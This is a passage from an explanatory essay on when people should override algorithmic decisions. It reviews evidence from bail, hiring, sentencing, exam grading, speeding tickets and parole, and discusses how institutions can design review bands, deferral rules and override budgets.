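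The comparison with random release is much less certain, with a margin of error so wide that the true share of judges could be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all. Releasing the people the algorithm recommended would have produced only about one percentage point less misconduct than releasing the same number at random, so a judge didn't have to be very bad to do worse than both. The table also shows a lower misconduct rate for releasing everyone than for the defendants the judges released, but that difference is small enough to be chance. Releasing everyone would still have meant more misconduct in total, about 15 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13, because the judges jailed 17 percent of defendants.

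These judges also had little chance to learn anything useful. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. By contrast, the Chinese loan officers who improved on an AI system's terms talked to each borrower for about half an hour. The bail results are therefore strong evidence against quick overrides based on paperwork, but weaker evidence against review by someone who has time to make inquiries.

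### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to pick out the successful 10 percent, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm (the weaker judges) with all the others (the stronger judges).

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference to which group a judge fell into. Only police work did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the stronger judges.

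The difference seems to lie in how judges used private information. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm already had. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so they were apparently adding useful information. The weaker judges would have made fewer mistakes by applying their usual habits mechanically, as the model did.

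The written reports contained details that the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the stronger judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more willing to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, even though these facts do predict misconduct.

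The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate did not detectably change. Such a case is almost no help in predicting what the next defendant will do, and usually a different judge had released the defendant involved. Across all the judges, the fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. This is the study's clearest example of overrides bringing back the inconsistency and bias that an algorithm is supposed to prevent.

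The two groups also set different conditions for release. The weaker judges relied more on money bail, although the reports did not tell them what a defendant could afford. The stronger judges more often ordered drug or alcohol treatment, supervision, or no contact with the victim. Treatment and supervision might themselves prevent misconduct, so some of the stronger judges' success may have come from helping the people they released rather than from better predicting whom to release.

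In a survey of 28 of the judges, the more accurate ones said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well, so a court could in principle let only judges with good records override the algorithm.

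Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges use the algorithm any better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. This fits Albright's argument that recommendations offer political cover. It also suggests that fewer lenient overrides don't automatically make the public safer.

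### Hiring managers and merchants

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied a job test at 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The median worker left after 99 days. Because turnover was a serious problem for these firms, the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed.

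Introducing the test increased that time by just over 25 percent. Hoffman and colleagues then looked at what happened when managers went against the test, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. Managers who made more exceptions should have hired better workers if they did so only when they had information the test didn't capture, and worse workers if they did so out of favouritism or overconfidence.

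Managers whose rate of exceptions to the test's recommendations was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6 percent less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. At locations with exception rates that far above average, the benefit of introducing the test fell from just over 25 percent to about 9 percent. The extra exceptions showed no sign of bringing in more productive workers.

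Some rejected applicants got a job at the same firm in a later month, which allowed a more direct check. Green and yellow applicants whom a manager had passed over for a red one stayed in the job 12 to 14 percent longer than the red applicant. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4 percent longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have made an exception. But the result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. A bigger limitation is that the result may not apply to other kinds of work. These managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes, and an interview may reveal more about a candidate for a complex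 job. The finding is also an average, so some managers may have made good exceptions.

Leniency can also harm other applicants, an effect that is easier to see in hiring than in lending. When the number of jobs is fixed, an exception for a yellow applicant takes a place from a green one. The manager may feel generous towards the person he interviewed, but the applicant who lost her place probably never finds out.

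Businesses have seen similar losses when staff override software that makes decisions about products. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that merchants at a car-parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77 percent when they overrode its software. Their overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining products. One likely reason is that software has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, so human knowledge can add more. At Zalando, an online retailer where algorithms set most prices, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that managers' interventions can also reduce profits, especially interventions that could be expected to do badly.

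Evidence from medicine supports both sides. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who found that most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification in how patients respond to treatment. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. People can depart from a rule because of expertise or error, and we can't tell which from the number of departures alone.

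### Managers who dislike giving low ratings

Even a reviewer who knows the algorithm is right may override it to avoid an unpleasant conversation. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys. They asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate an imaginary employee with the help of an algorithm that rated the employee's customer relationships. About 60 percent used the algorithm's rating when it was high, but only about 42 percent when it was low.

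The algorithm was the same in both cases, so doubts about its general quality can't explain the difference. Managers' reluctance to use the low rating was associated with worry about damaging their relationship with the employee. That worry is understandable but unrelated to how well the employee did her job. Acting on it would also favour people the manager has to face over people he never meets. The Chinese loan officers may have had a similar problem, since they did worse with borrowers from their home town.

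Letting managers change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback raised use of the low rating to 63 percent. The option to adjust the final rating did not make them more willing to use a low one. Managers who could change the weights also felt they understood the algorithm better. It is less clear that their ratings became more accurate, because a manager who can change the weights may also be able to change the resulting rating.

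UNSW Business School suggests that an algorithm could make leniency worse by making a manager's personal choices look objective. That is plausible, but the experiment measured whether managers used the rating, not whether anyone else was misled. The employee was also imaginary, and a manager who had to deliver a low rating to a real colleague would probably be even more tempted to ignore it.

### Young defendants in Virginia

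In all these cases, the reviewer and the institution were supposed to want the same thing. Criminal sentencing is different because judges also have to consider what an offender deserves. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019; journal version 2024), Stevenson and Doleac examined what happened when Virginia judges received risk scores before sentencing people for felonies. The algorithm recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders.

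The scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. This was partly because judges were consistently lenient toward young defendants, although young people are more likely to reoffend and age was one of the most important inputs to the score.

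Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. A judge who gives a 19-year-old less time than his risk score suggests may know that he is likely to offend again and still think he deserves less punishment than a man of 40. This leniency would be a mistake if the only aim of a sentence were to prevent crime. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' prediction errors by overlooking such conflicts between the aims of sentencing.

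This objection applies less to the bail study, because the law there required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who jailed a low-risk defendant for some other reason was not following that law.

The defence also covers only aims that the institution accepts. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Virginia's judges departed from the algorithm in ways that correlated with race, giving Black defendants longer sentences, which no accepted purpose of sentencing justifies. Judges used the same discretion to show mercy to the young, so a court that allows such mercy has to find some way to prevent unequal treatment by race.

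In simulations by Stevenson and Doleac, full compliance with the algorithm's recommendations would not have removed the racial gap and might have widened it slightly. The largest change would have been relatively more imprisonment for people under 23. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that full compliance would also have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment overall, while slightly increasing reoffending.

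Instead of relying on individual judges to be lenient to young people, a state could remove age from the score or give young defendants a different cutoff, which would be a more detailed rule in Kaplow's sense. Every 19-year-old would then benefit, including those who come before a severe judge. A score without age would predict reoffending less well, but Virginia's judges were in effect already giving up some accuracy, unevenly, by being lenient to young defendants.

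### Reviewers who approve everything

Besides overriding the algorithm too often or for bad reasons, reviewers can override it too rarely. In a 2022 article on policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people often defer to the software through automation bias, so they miss the errors they are there to catch. He also argued that the promise that a person will check each decision makes a poor system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt software it would otherwise have struggled to defend.

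A benefits officer who has to review 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If her manager asks for an explanation only when she disagrees with the software, she will probably approve nearly all the recommendations. If the software wrongly refuses ten people, most of those refusals will go through under her name, and the agency can truthfully say that a human made the final decision.

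Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges often override algorithms and show little sign of relying on them too heavily. In the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment with judges, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time. Their error rates were not significantly different from those of judges who didn't see them. In Virginia, the influence of risk scores faded over time, whereas growing automation bias would have strengthened it.

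Judges may not be typical, though, because they have more independence than a benefits officer and are used to disagreeing with the advice they get. Agreement rates are also a poor measure of rubber-stamping, since a careful reviewer would agree with a good algorithm most of the time. A better test is how reviewers respond when the algorithm is wrong. At the Allegheny County hotline, where a fault produced some false scores, workers caught part of the problem but still investigated more than half of the families whose reports the tool had marked by mistake.

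Green's argument doesn't support dropping the reviewer, though it is sometimes read that way. If the benefits officer approves every decision the algorithm makes, removing her saves her salary but leaves the ten wrongful refusals in place. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm in the first place and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

The case for holding to an algorithm's decision therefore depends on how good the algorithm is. The one in the mid-Atlantic city was developed and tested on local defendants and updated several times. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared another widely used bail algorithm with judges deciding alone, and found that its recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' decisions. Following the algorithm would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

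## What happens near a cutoff when officials can bend it

Arguments for and against overrides rest on claims about who gets exceptions and what happens to those people afterwards. Researchers have checked these claims for school exams in New York, speeding tickets in Florida and parole in Georgia by looking at cases close to a cutoff, which are alike in most respects but may end very differently.

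Only Georgia used a predictive risk score. The exam and ticket cutoffs are mechanical rules. A pupil passes with 65 points, and a driver pays a bigger fine at ten miles an hour or more over the limit. A teacher or police officer who bends such a rule isn't correcting a faulty prediction, so these two cases can't show whether people know more than a model. But they do show how officials behave when someone is just on the wrong side of a cutoff and they can move that person across it, as a bank's reviewer can.

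Exceptions to a cutoff should go to people for whom they do more good than harm. Similar people should have a similar chance of getting one, and exceptions should be rare enough that the cutoff still constrains decisions.

### How bending shows up in the data

High school pupils in New York State take the Regents exams, which are scored from 0 to 100. They needed 65 in each of five core subjects for a Regents diploma, and for some years 55 was enough for a lower diploma. Teachers at the pupil's own school used to grade the exams. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) studied what happened when those teachers raised scores that fell just short.

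Their method works because exam scores normally form a smooth curve. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the curve predicts 1,000 pupils at each score from 60 to 65, and the cutoff is 65. If only 600 pupils got each score from 60 to 64 and 3,000 got 65, then there are 2,000 fewer pupils than predicted below the cutoff and 2,000 more at it. Graders probably raised 40 percent of the near misses. Economists call this pile-up on the favourable side of a threshold "bunching".

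Dee and colleagues studied 1.6 million core exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a curve to the scores well away from the cutoffs and used it to predict how many pupils should have scored near them. They estimate that teachers raised about 44 percent of the scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff, or nearly 6 percent of all the exams.

Innocent explanations don't account for the bunching here. Pupils couldn't aim for exactly 65, because only graders had the charts that converted raw points into final scores. Schools had to regrade maths and science exams that scored between 60 and 64, so some increases might have been honest corrections. But honest regrading would have lowered some scores and raised others well past the cutoff, and almost all the extra exams in those subjects landed exactly on 55 or 65. The city's younger pupils also took tests with important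 cutoffs, but the state graded those centrally, and the scores showed no bunching.

Speeding tickets in Florida show the same pattern. A ticket for ten miles an hour over the limit costs about $75 more than one for nine over, but the officer decides what speed to write down. According to EconoFact's *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), over 30 percent of the Florida Highway Patrol's speeding tickets are for exactly nine over, and less than 1 percent are for eight or ten.

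Drivers' knowledge of the fines does not explain why tickets bunch at nine over the limit. If drivers were choosing that speed to avoid a higher fine, every officer's tickets would bunch there, but about a third of officers write almost no tickets at that speed.

Comparing officials only works if they handle similar cases. In a draft of *A Few Bad Apples?*, Goncalves and Mello (2018) checked that drivers' characteristics did not predict whether they met a lenient officer at a given place and time. They also found that strict officers wrote as many tickets as lenient ones. The strict officers' tickets therefore show roughly how fast drivers stopped by either group were going, and comparing the lenient officers' tickets with them shows how many drivers got a discount. Angelova and colleagues used a court's rota in much the same way to compare bail judges.

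A bank can use both methods, but bunching will reveal only some kinds of bending. If a reviewer approves a woman who scored 197 when the cutoff is 200, her score stays at 197, so the bank would have to compare approval rates at each score and for each reviewer to detect the bending. But if staff can see an applicant's score and re-enter her income or job until the score reaches 200, too many applicants will score exactly 200. The bank's records will show these cases as ordinary approvals, not overrides.

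### Pupils who would have failed

In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the suspicious exam scores. That May, the state's Board of Regents told schools to stop regrading exams that fell just short of a cutoff, and it later barred teachers from grading their own pupils' exams. To find out how the raised scores had affected pupils, Dee and colleagues compared pupils near the cutoff before and after these reforms. They used higher-scoring pupils, whom the reforms shouldn't have affected, to account for other changes over time.

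Having a score raised made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate within four years. But it also made her about 10 points less likely to take the courses for an advanced diploma, apparently because she never had to go back and learn the basics. The second estimate is less certain and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Dee and colleagues also estimated what became of the pupils who failed because teachers had stopped raising scores. Out of every 100:

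| What happened after the pupil failed | Pupils |
|---|---|
| Retook the exam, passed and graduated with an ordinary diploma | About 50 |
| Never passed, but would not have graduated anyway | About 23 |
| Never passed, and missed a diploma because of it | About 17 |
| Retook the exam, passed and went on to advanced courses she would otherwise have skipped | About 10 |

A raised score therefore helped 17 pupils, hurt ten, and for most of the others changed little except whether they had to retake the exam. The exceptions did more good than harm if a diploma matters much more than advanced courses, which is a reasonable view. But the study couldn't follow the pupils into college or work, or measure whether a Regents diploma became less valuable because employers and colleges could rely on it less.

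Teachers would have done better still if they had raised scores only for the 17 pupils, but it isn't clear that they could tell who those pupils were. Within a school, teachers were more likely to help near-miss pupils who behaved well and attended regularly, and these were probably not the pupils most at risk of dropping out.

Studies elsewhere have also had mixed results. Dee and colleagues cite research in Sweden, where raising a pupil's score led to an extra half-year to a year of education. In Romania, cameras in exam rooms reduced both cheating and poor pupils' access to college. But a US study found that pupils at middle schools where teachers had cheated on tests were more likely to drop out of high school.

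### Drivers who get a discount

A speeding ticket is meant to make the driver slow down in future, so discounts do harm if smaller fines deter less. Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, measured this effect using about 1.7 million Florida tickets. Officers on the same beat and shift differed a lot in how often they gave discounts, so whether a driver got one depended partly on luck.

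A fine that was $125 higher made a driver 1.6 percentage points less likely to get another traffic ticket in the following year, and slightly reduced her chance of a crash. The crash result is useful because it doesn't depend on the next officer's mood, which partly determines whether a driver gets a new ticket.

Goncalves and Mello then estimated that reoffending would fall by only about 2.2 percent if officers had no discretion and every driver paid the full fine. About half of that drop would come from fining more people heavily. The other half would arise because the drivers who now get discounts are deterred more by a full fine than other drivers are.

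The officers were reasonably good at judging risk, though. If everyone had received a discount, the drivers they chose to fine heavily would have reoffended about 15 percent more often than those they let off lightly. But risky drivers may also ignore fines.

Suppose one driver has a 40 percent chance of speeding again whatever he pays, while another has a 20 percent chance after a small fine and a 15 percent chance after a large one. An officer who gives only the first driver the large fine has correctly picked the greater risk, but the fine doesn't lower that driver's chance of speeding again. Giving the second driver the large fine would do more for road safety.

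Giving the larger fine to the worse driver may still be fair, and Goncalves and Mello don't claim that officers are wrong to do it. But a risk score has the same limitation. A model that predicts who will reoffend doesn't necessarily predict who will respond to punishment, treatment or supervision, and neither does a reviewer who is good at spotting risk. Finding out who responds requires comparing similar people who were treated differently.

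### Closer supervision of parolees in Georgia

In Georgia, an algorithm gives each parolee a score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialized supervision, the most intensive level, for 9 and 10. Parole officers can choose a different level. *Striking a Balance*, a draft paper by Assamidanov and Powell (2023), covers people who left prison on parole between 2013 and 2015 and focuses on 8,352 whose scores were next to one of the cutoffs.

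Officers followed the algorithm in 6,157 of those cases. They made 1,254 lenient overrides and 941 harsh ones. (The draft's summary table swaps the two override counts, but its averages and its breakdown by recommended level match only the counts given here.) Within three years, police had arrested 62 percent of the parolees whose officers followed the algorithm, 63 percent of those with lenient overrides and 55 percent of those with harsh overrides.

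Those totals mix people with different recommendations. An officer can't make a harsh override for someone already recommended for the highest level, or a lenient one for someone recommended for the lowest. It is fairer to make the comparison separately for each recommended level.

| Recommended supervision | Rearrested, algorithm followed | Rearrested, harsh override | Rearrested, lenient override |
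|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5% | 51.8% | – |
| High | 63.3% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| Specialized | 68.1% | – | 66.6% |

Compared with people who had the same recommendation, parolees with harsh overrides had a rearrest rate about five percentage points lower on average, rather than seven. The rate for those with lenient overrides was about one point lower, rather than one point higher. After adjusting for differences such as criminal history, Assamidanov and Powell estimate a reduction of 5.2 to 8 points after harsh overrides and find no significant change after lenient ones.

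The override also changed how closely an officer watched the parolee, so the result does not show that officers spotted dangerous people whom the algorithm had missed. If closer supervision reduces rearrests for almost anyone, parolees picked at random would also have done better. Good judgement would mean choosing parolees who gain more from supervision than others with the same score, and the study has no comparison that tests whether officers did this.

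Another possibility is that officers gave harsh overrides to people who were already less likely to be rearrested. Parolees with harsh overrides had fewer past arrests for felonies and drug offences than those whose officers followed the algorithm, and were about a year older. But they also had more convictions for violence and had spent longer in prison, 2.5 years on average compared with 1.7. Officers may have been reacting to how serious a new crime would be, while the study counted any new arrest, however minor.

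Assamidanov and Powell argue the opposite, that officers probably chose people with a higher risk of rearrest for harsh overrides, so the true benefit of these overrides is even larger than it looks. That follows only if officers were worried about the same outcome the study measured. They also report that Georgia assigned officers to parolees at random, so comparing parolees who happened to get an officer inclined to use harsh overrides with those who didn't could have helped settle the question. Instead, their main estimates compare overridden parolees with the rest, so unmeasured differences between the two groups may still affect the result.

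The lenient overrides are better evidence for discretion. The people who received them averaged 6.2 past felony arrests, compared with 5.6 for those whose officers followed the algorithm, but were rearrested no more often despite lighter supervision. Officers may have picked people who could safely be supervised less. Or the extra supervision may do little for people near a cutoff, in which case the state could drop it for all of them. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with a large benefit from harsh overrides, unless officers were choosing well in both directions.

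### Who gets the exceptions

Even an exception that helps people is unfair if it depends on who asks for it. In Florida, 34 percent of tickets for white drivers were for nine miles an hour over the limit, compared with 25 percent for minority drivers. Minority drivers were going about one mile an hour faster when officers stopped them, which is too little to explain the gap. Goncalves and Mello (2021) estimate in *A Few Bad Apples?* that 42 percent of officers discriminate.

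EconoFact reports that so many officers are involved that removing the most discriminatory 5 percent would barely narrow the gap, and that hiring more women and minority officers would narrow it only modestly. Reassigning officers would narrow it much more. The officers who gave the fewest discounts overall tended to work in counties with large minority populations, and in a simulation that sent the most lenient officers there instead, the gap almost disappeared.

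The racial gap in Kentucky's bail decisions arose in a similar way. An institution that checks only whether each reviewer treats everyone alike can therefore miss a large inequality. For example, each of a bank's reviewers might be even-handed, but applicants from one district could still get fewer exceptions because the strictest reviewer handles their files.

A speed camera that fined every driver for the speed it recorded would give no discounts. Officers who never give discounts are the nearest human equivalent, and their tickets suggest that a small racial gap in fines would remain because of the difference in speed between racial groups. A city that put the cameras mostly in minority neighbourhoods would also create a new inequality, even with no biased officers.

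In New York, a pupil's chance of having a near miss raised to a pass depended heavily on her school. Teachers raised about 24 percent of near misses at schools near the bottom of the range and about 56 percent at schools near the top. Differences in the kinds of pupils at each school explained little of this variation. Practices also varied between subjects within the same school, and they lasted longer where the same teachers stayed, so it seems that much depended on who was grading.

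Race also made a difference. Black and Hispanic pupils had a larger share of their exams raised than other pupils, because more of them scored near a cutoff. But among pupils who had narrowly failed, teachers were somewhat less likely to raise the scores of Black and Hispanic pupils. Dee and colleagues estimate that, overall, the practice slightly narrowed the gap in graduation rates between Black and white pupils, from 16.1 percentage points to 15.6.

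In Georgia, the harsh overrides are more worrying than the lenient ones. Judging from the published averages, about 13 percent of Black parolees near a cutoff received a harsh override, compared with about 9 percent of white parolees, while about 15 percent of each group received a lenient one. These figures don't adjust for differences in criminal history or recommended supervision, so they justify investigating but don't prove discrimination.

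### When exceptions become routine

An exception is supposed to rest on something unusual about the case. Officials in all three places made exceptions near the cutoffs far too often for every one to have involved a very unusual case. Georgia's parole officers, for example, overrode 26 percent of the recommendations near the cutoffs. A crude rule may need many exceptions, so a high rate doesn't prove that officials have stopped thinking about individual cases, but it is a reason to check whether they have.

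New York's teachers seem to have been following a custom when they raised near misses. Dee and colleagues found that teachers had raised an even larger share of them, about 60 percent, before schools faced penalties for poor exam results. Some schools took part in an experiment that paid staff bonuses for better results, and their teachers raised slightly fewer near misses than teachers elsewhere. Wanting to help pupils graduate can't be the whole explanation either, because teachers also raised 37 percent of near misses in optional subjects such as physics. The researchers conclude that teachers mostly wanted to spare their pupils the consequences of narrowly failing.

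The state had unintentionally made this easier by requiring a second look at maths and science exams just below the cutoff but not at those just above it. Realistically, that review could only turn fails into passes. A bank that sends reviewers only its narrow refusals would create the same problem. Its reviewers could never catch an applicant who scored 204 and shouldn't have had a loan, and over time they might come to see approving the near misses as their job.

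Banning regrading stopped most of the score raising. In June 2010 teachers raised between 62 and 73 percent of near misses at the 65 cutoff, and a year later, after the ban, they raised between 13 and 17 percent. In June 2012, some schools joined a trial of central grading, in which teachers from other schools did the grading. Those schools had almost no raised scores, while the others still raised about 12 percent of near misses.

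The reform made the cutoff mean the same thing at every school, but it ended a practice that had helped about 1,000 more pupils a year graduate in New York City. The state could have kept some of that benefit by lowering the pass mark to 60. Every pupil with a 62 would then have passed, regardless of her school or whether her teachers liked her. But if teachers had kept grading their own pupils, they might have started raising scores of 58, because some pupils will narrowly miss any pass mark.

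## How to design human review that allows exceptions

Some people will narrowly miss any cutoff, so an institution that wants to allow exceptions has to decide who can make them, in which cases and with what information. It also has to pay for the reviewers' time, which limits how many cases they can check.

### Choosing the cases

In the earlier lending example, 20 of the 100 applicants just below the cutoff were good prospects, and a reviewer who approved exactly those 20 earned the bank 10 units, where one unit is the profit on a repaid loan. If each review costs 0.05 units, checking all 100 applicants costs 5 units, so the bank keeps half of the gain. If the reviewer also checked the 100 applicants just above the cutoff and found nobody to refuse, the reviews would cost 10 units in total and the bank would break even.

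Reviewing applicants on both sides of the cutoff makes sense if there are mistakes to find on both sides. Suppose 20 of the applicants above the cutoff have only a 0.7 chance of repaying. Each of those loans loses 0.5 units on average, so a reviewer who refused all 20 would save the bank another 10 units.

| Cases reviewed | Gain from overrides | Cost of review | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 below the cutoff | 10 | 5 | +5 |
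| 100 on each side, nobody to refuse | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 on each side, 20 bad risks refused | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| 100 below, only 12 of 20 approvals are good prospects | 3.8 | 5 | −1.2 |

The last row shows how review costs raise the standard for reviewers. The bank gains if at least eight of the 20 people the reviewer approves are good prospects when review is free, but the minimum rises to 14 when each review costs 0.05 units.

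The same calculation determines how wide the review band should be. Further below the cutoff, perhaps only five applicants in 100 are good prospects. Finding them would earn 2.5 units and cost 5, so the band should end before that point. The bank won't know these numbers in advance, but it can review a few hundred cases at different distances from the cutoff to see where exceptions earn more than the reviews cost.

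A review band misses people whose scores are far from the cutoff but unreliable. A seasonal worker might score 150 mainly because the bank has lent to very few people like her. With deferral, the software instead passes a case to a person whenever its prediction is too uncertain, whatever the score.

One sign that a prediction is uncertain is that equally good models disagree about it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, trained two models on slightly different years of admissions data from a selective US university. The models were about equally accurate, but they put 73 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. They disagreed most about applicants in the middle of the ranking and least about those at the top and bottom. A bank could train two lending models in the same way and send a reviewer the applicants whom only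 one would approve.

Deferring to a reviewer when two models disagree catches only the errors that the models don't share. If both treat a winter without wages as unemployment, both will refuse a seasonal worker and no reviewer will see her file. Deferral can also send reviewers cases they can't predict any better than the software can, because the outcome depends on things that haven't happened yet.

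*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) raises two other problems with deferral, in which either the software or an unassisted human decides each case. An institution can't use it if a human has to make every final decision. It also doesn't combine the software's information with the human's.

A reviewer doesn't have to examine the whole file. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) had a language model assess ten aspects of about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. When they added 20 to 30 percent of the human assessments, they could predict each paper's final review score about as well as with all of them. In the simplest version of their method, a human opinion on an aspect is more useful if that aspect matters a lot to the final score and the AI's assessment leaves a lot of doubt about it.

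For a loan, this is a reason to ask about a new job rather than recheck an income figure the model already has. The Chinese loan officers described earlier did worse when they asked for figures the AI had already processed. But Tan and colleagues treated the human assessments as correct, so their results show how to save reviewers' time but not whether reviewers improve decisions.

### A limited number of overrides

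An institution may also want to limit how many exceptions each reviewer makes. New York's teachers had no limit, and they raised almost half of the scores just below the cutoff. Where reviewers allocate hospital beds or flats, the supply already limits the number of exceptions.

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models how a caseworker should use a limited supply of K overrides over T periods. In each period, two households want help and she can help only one. The rule picks the needier household, but the other would sometimes benefit more. She can see how much more, and that difference is the gain from an override. She should override only if the gain is larger than what the override would be worth if she saved it for later.

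The simplest interesting case has two days and one override (T = 2, K = 1). Suppose the rule is right on half of all days, and an override would gain 6 units on the other half. If she saves her override for the second day, it will be worth 3 units on average, because half the time she will have no use for it. So on the first day she should use it for any gain above 3. On the second day, she should use it for any gain, since it is about to expire.

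With more days or more overrides, the threshold is the difference between two expected values:

threshold = W(τ − 1, k) − W(τ − 1, k − 1)

Here τ is the number of days left including today, k is the number of overrides left, and W(τ, k) is the total gain she can expect from k overrides over τ days. In the two-day case, W(1, 1) is 3 and W(1, 0) is 0, so the threshold is 3. With three days and one override left, the threshold rises to 4.5 because she has more chances to use the override well later. With two days and two overrides left, it falls to zero.

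Rare large gains should make her more patient. The table compares two made-up offices where an override gains the same amount on average.

| | Similar gains | Rare emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Possible gains | 6 units on 50% of days | 2 units on 40% of days, 22 units on 10% |
| Average gain per day | 3 | 3 |
| Threshold on day one | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of overriding on day one | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of overriding on day two | 25% | 45% |

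In the office with rare emergencies, the caseworker passes up small gains on the first day in case an emergency comes up on the second. Pokharel and colleagues found a milder version of this in simulations that all had an average benefit of 1 unit per household. The threshold for an override was 0.371 when very large benefits were unusual and 0.581 when they were more common, so a gain of 0.5 justified an override only in the first case.

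Pokharel and colleagues also prove that the overall size of the gains doesn't affect how often a reviewer should override. If every gain were 100 times larger, the threshold would be too, and she would override just as often. A manager therefore can't tell how much good a team's overrides do by counting them.

Under a fixed budget, reviewers who still have overrides late in the year will use them on trivial cases, and those who have run out will have to refuse strong ones. An applicant with a good case would then lose her loan because of when she applied, which is hard to reconcile with everyone's right to be considered as an exception. A bank could reduce this problem by topping up the budget every month, or by requiring a second signature for further overrides once a reviewer has used it up. The model also assumes that the reviewer can see exactly how much an override would gain, and real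 reviewers can't.

### Homeless services in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed each household in an emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and took more resources. Because the caseworkers had no scoring tool, the researchers trained a simple decision tree to predict the usual placement from 34 facts about the household, and counted any other placement as an override.

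Caseworkers' overrides shifted towards whichever kind of place had recently opened up. When 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the past week, the odds that caseworkers would put a household in a shelter against the tree's prediction were 19 percent lower. The odds of an override in the other direction were 10 percent higher, though that result was only marginally significant.

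Overrides were also more common early in the week and early in the US government's fiscal year, which starts in October. The odds of an override were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41 percent lower in December than in October. The model predicts that overrides will be used early when most gains are about the same size.

These data are only descriptive, as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge for the calendar results. Households that have waited all weekend may be in worse shape on Monday, which would produce more unusual placements even if nobody was rationing them. The caseworkers had not been given a budget of overrides, and it is not surprising that they filled empty places. Some of the "overrides" may also have followed a local practice that the tree failed to pick up. Still, the records suggest that a household's chance of an exception depended partly on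 who had moved out the week before.

### Who can override, and in which direction

Reviewers differ in skill, as the bail judges did, so an institution could let only those with good records override the algorithm.

Building a record takes many cases, though. In the lending example, applicants just below the cutoff default 22.5 percent of the time, and good prospects default 10 percent of the time. A skilled reviewer who makes 20 exceptions should expect two defaults, and one who picks at random should expect four or five. But the random reviewer will have two or fewer about one time in seven, by luck. After 100 exceptions, a random reviewer is very unlikely to match a skilled one. Until then, a bank could let new reviewers propose exceptions for a colleague to approve.

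Another option is to allow only lenient overrides. Anyone above the cutoff could then count on approval, because no reviewer could turn them down out of a hunch or prejudice. In Georgia, a ban on harsh overrides would have removed the racial gap in how often parole officers used them.

The ban would also give up whatever reviewers can learn about people above the cutoff, which was worth 10 units in the lending example. And harsh overrides don't always widen racial gaps. Workers at the Allegheny County child-abuse hotline could override the algorithm in either direction. Cheng and colleagues (2022), cited by Lee and colleagues, compared how often reports about Black and white children led to an investigation. They found that the workers' judgement narrowed the gap from 20 percent under the algorithm alone to 9 percent.

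Letting reviewers overturn rejections but not approvals suits lending better than hiring, where an exception for one applicant takes the job from another. Even in lending, the bank would need to track how many exceptions its reviewers make.

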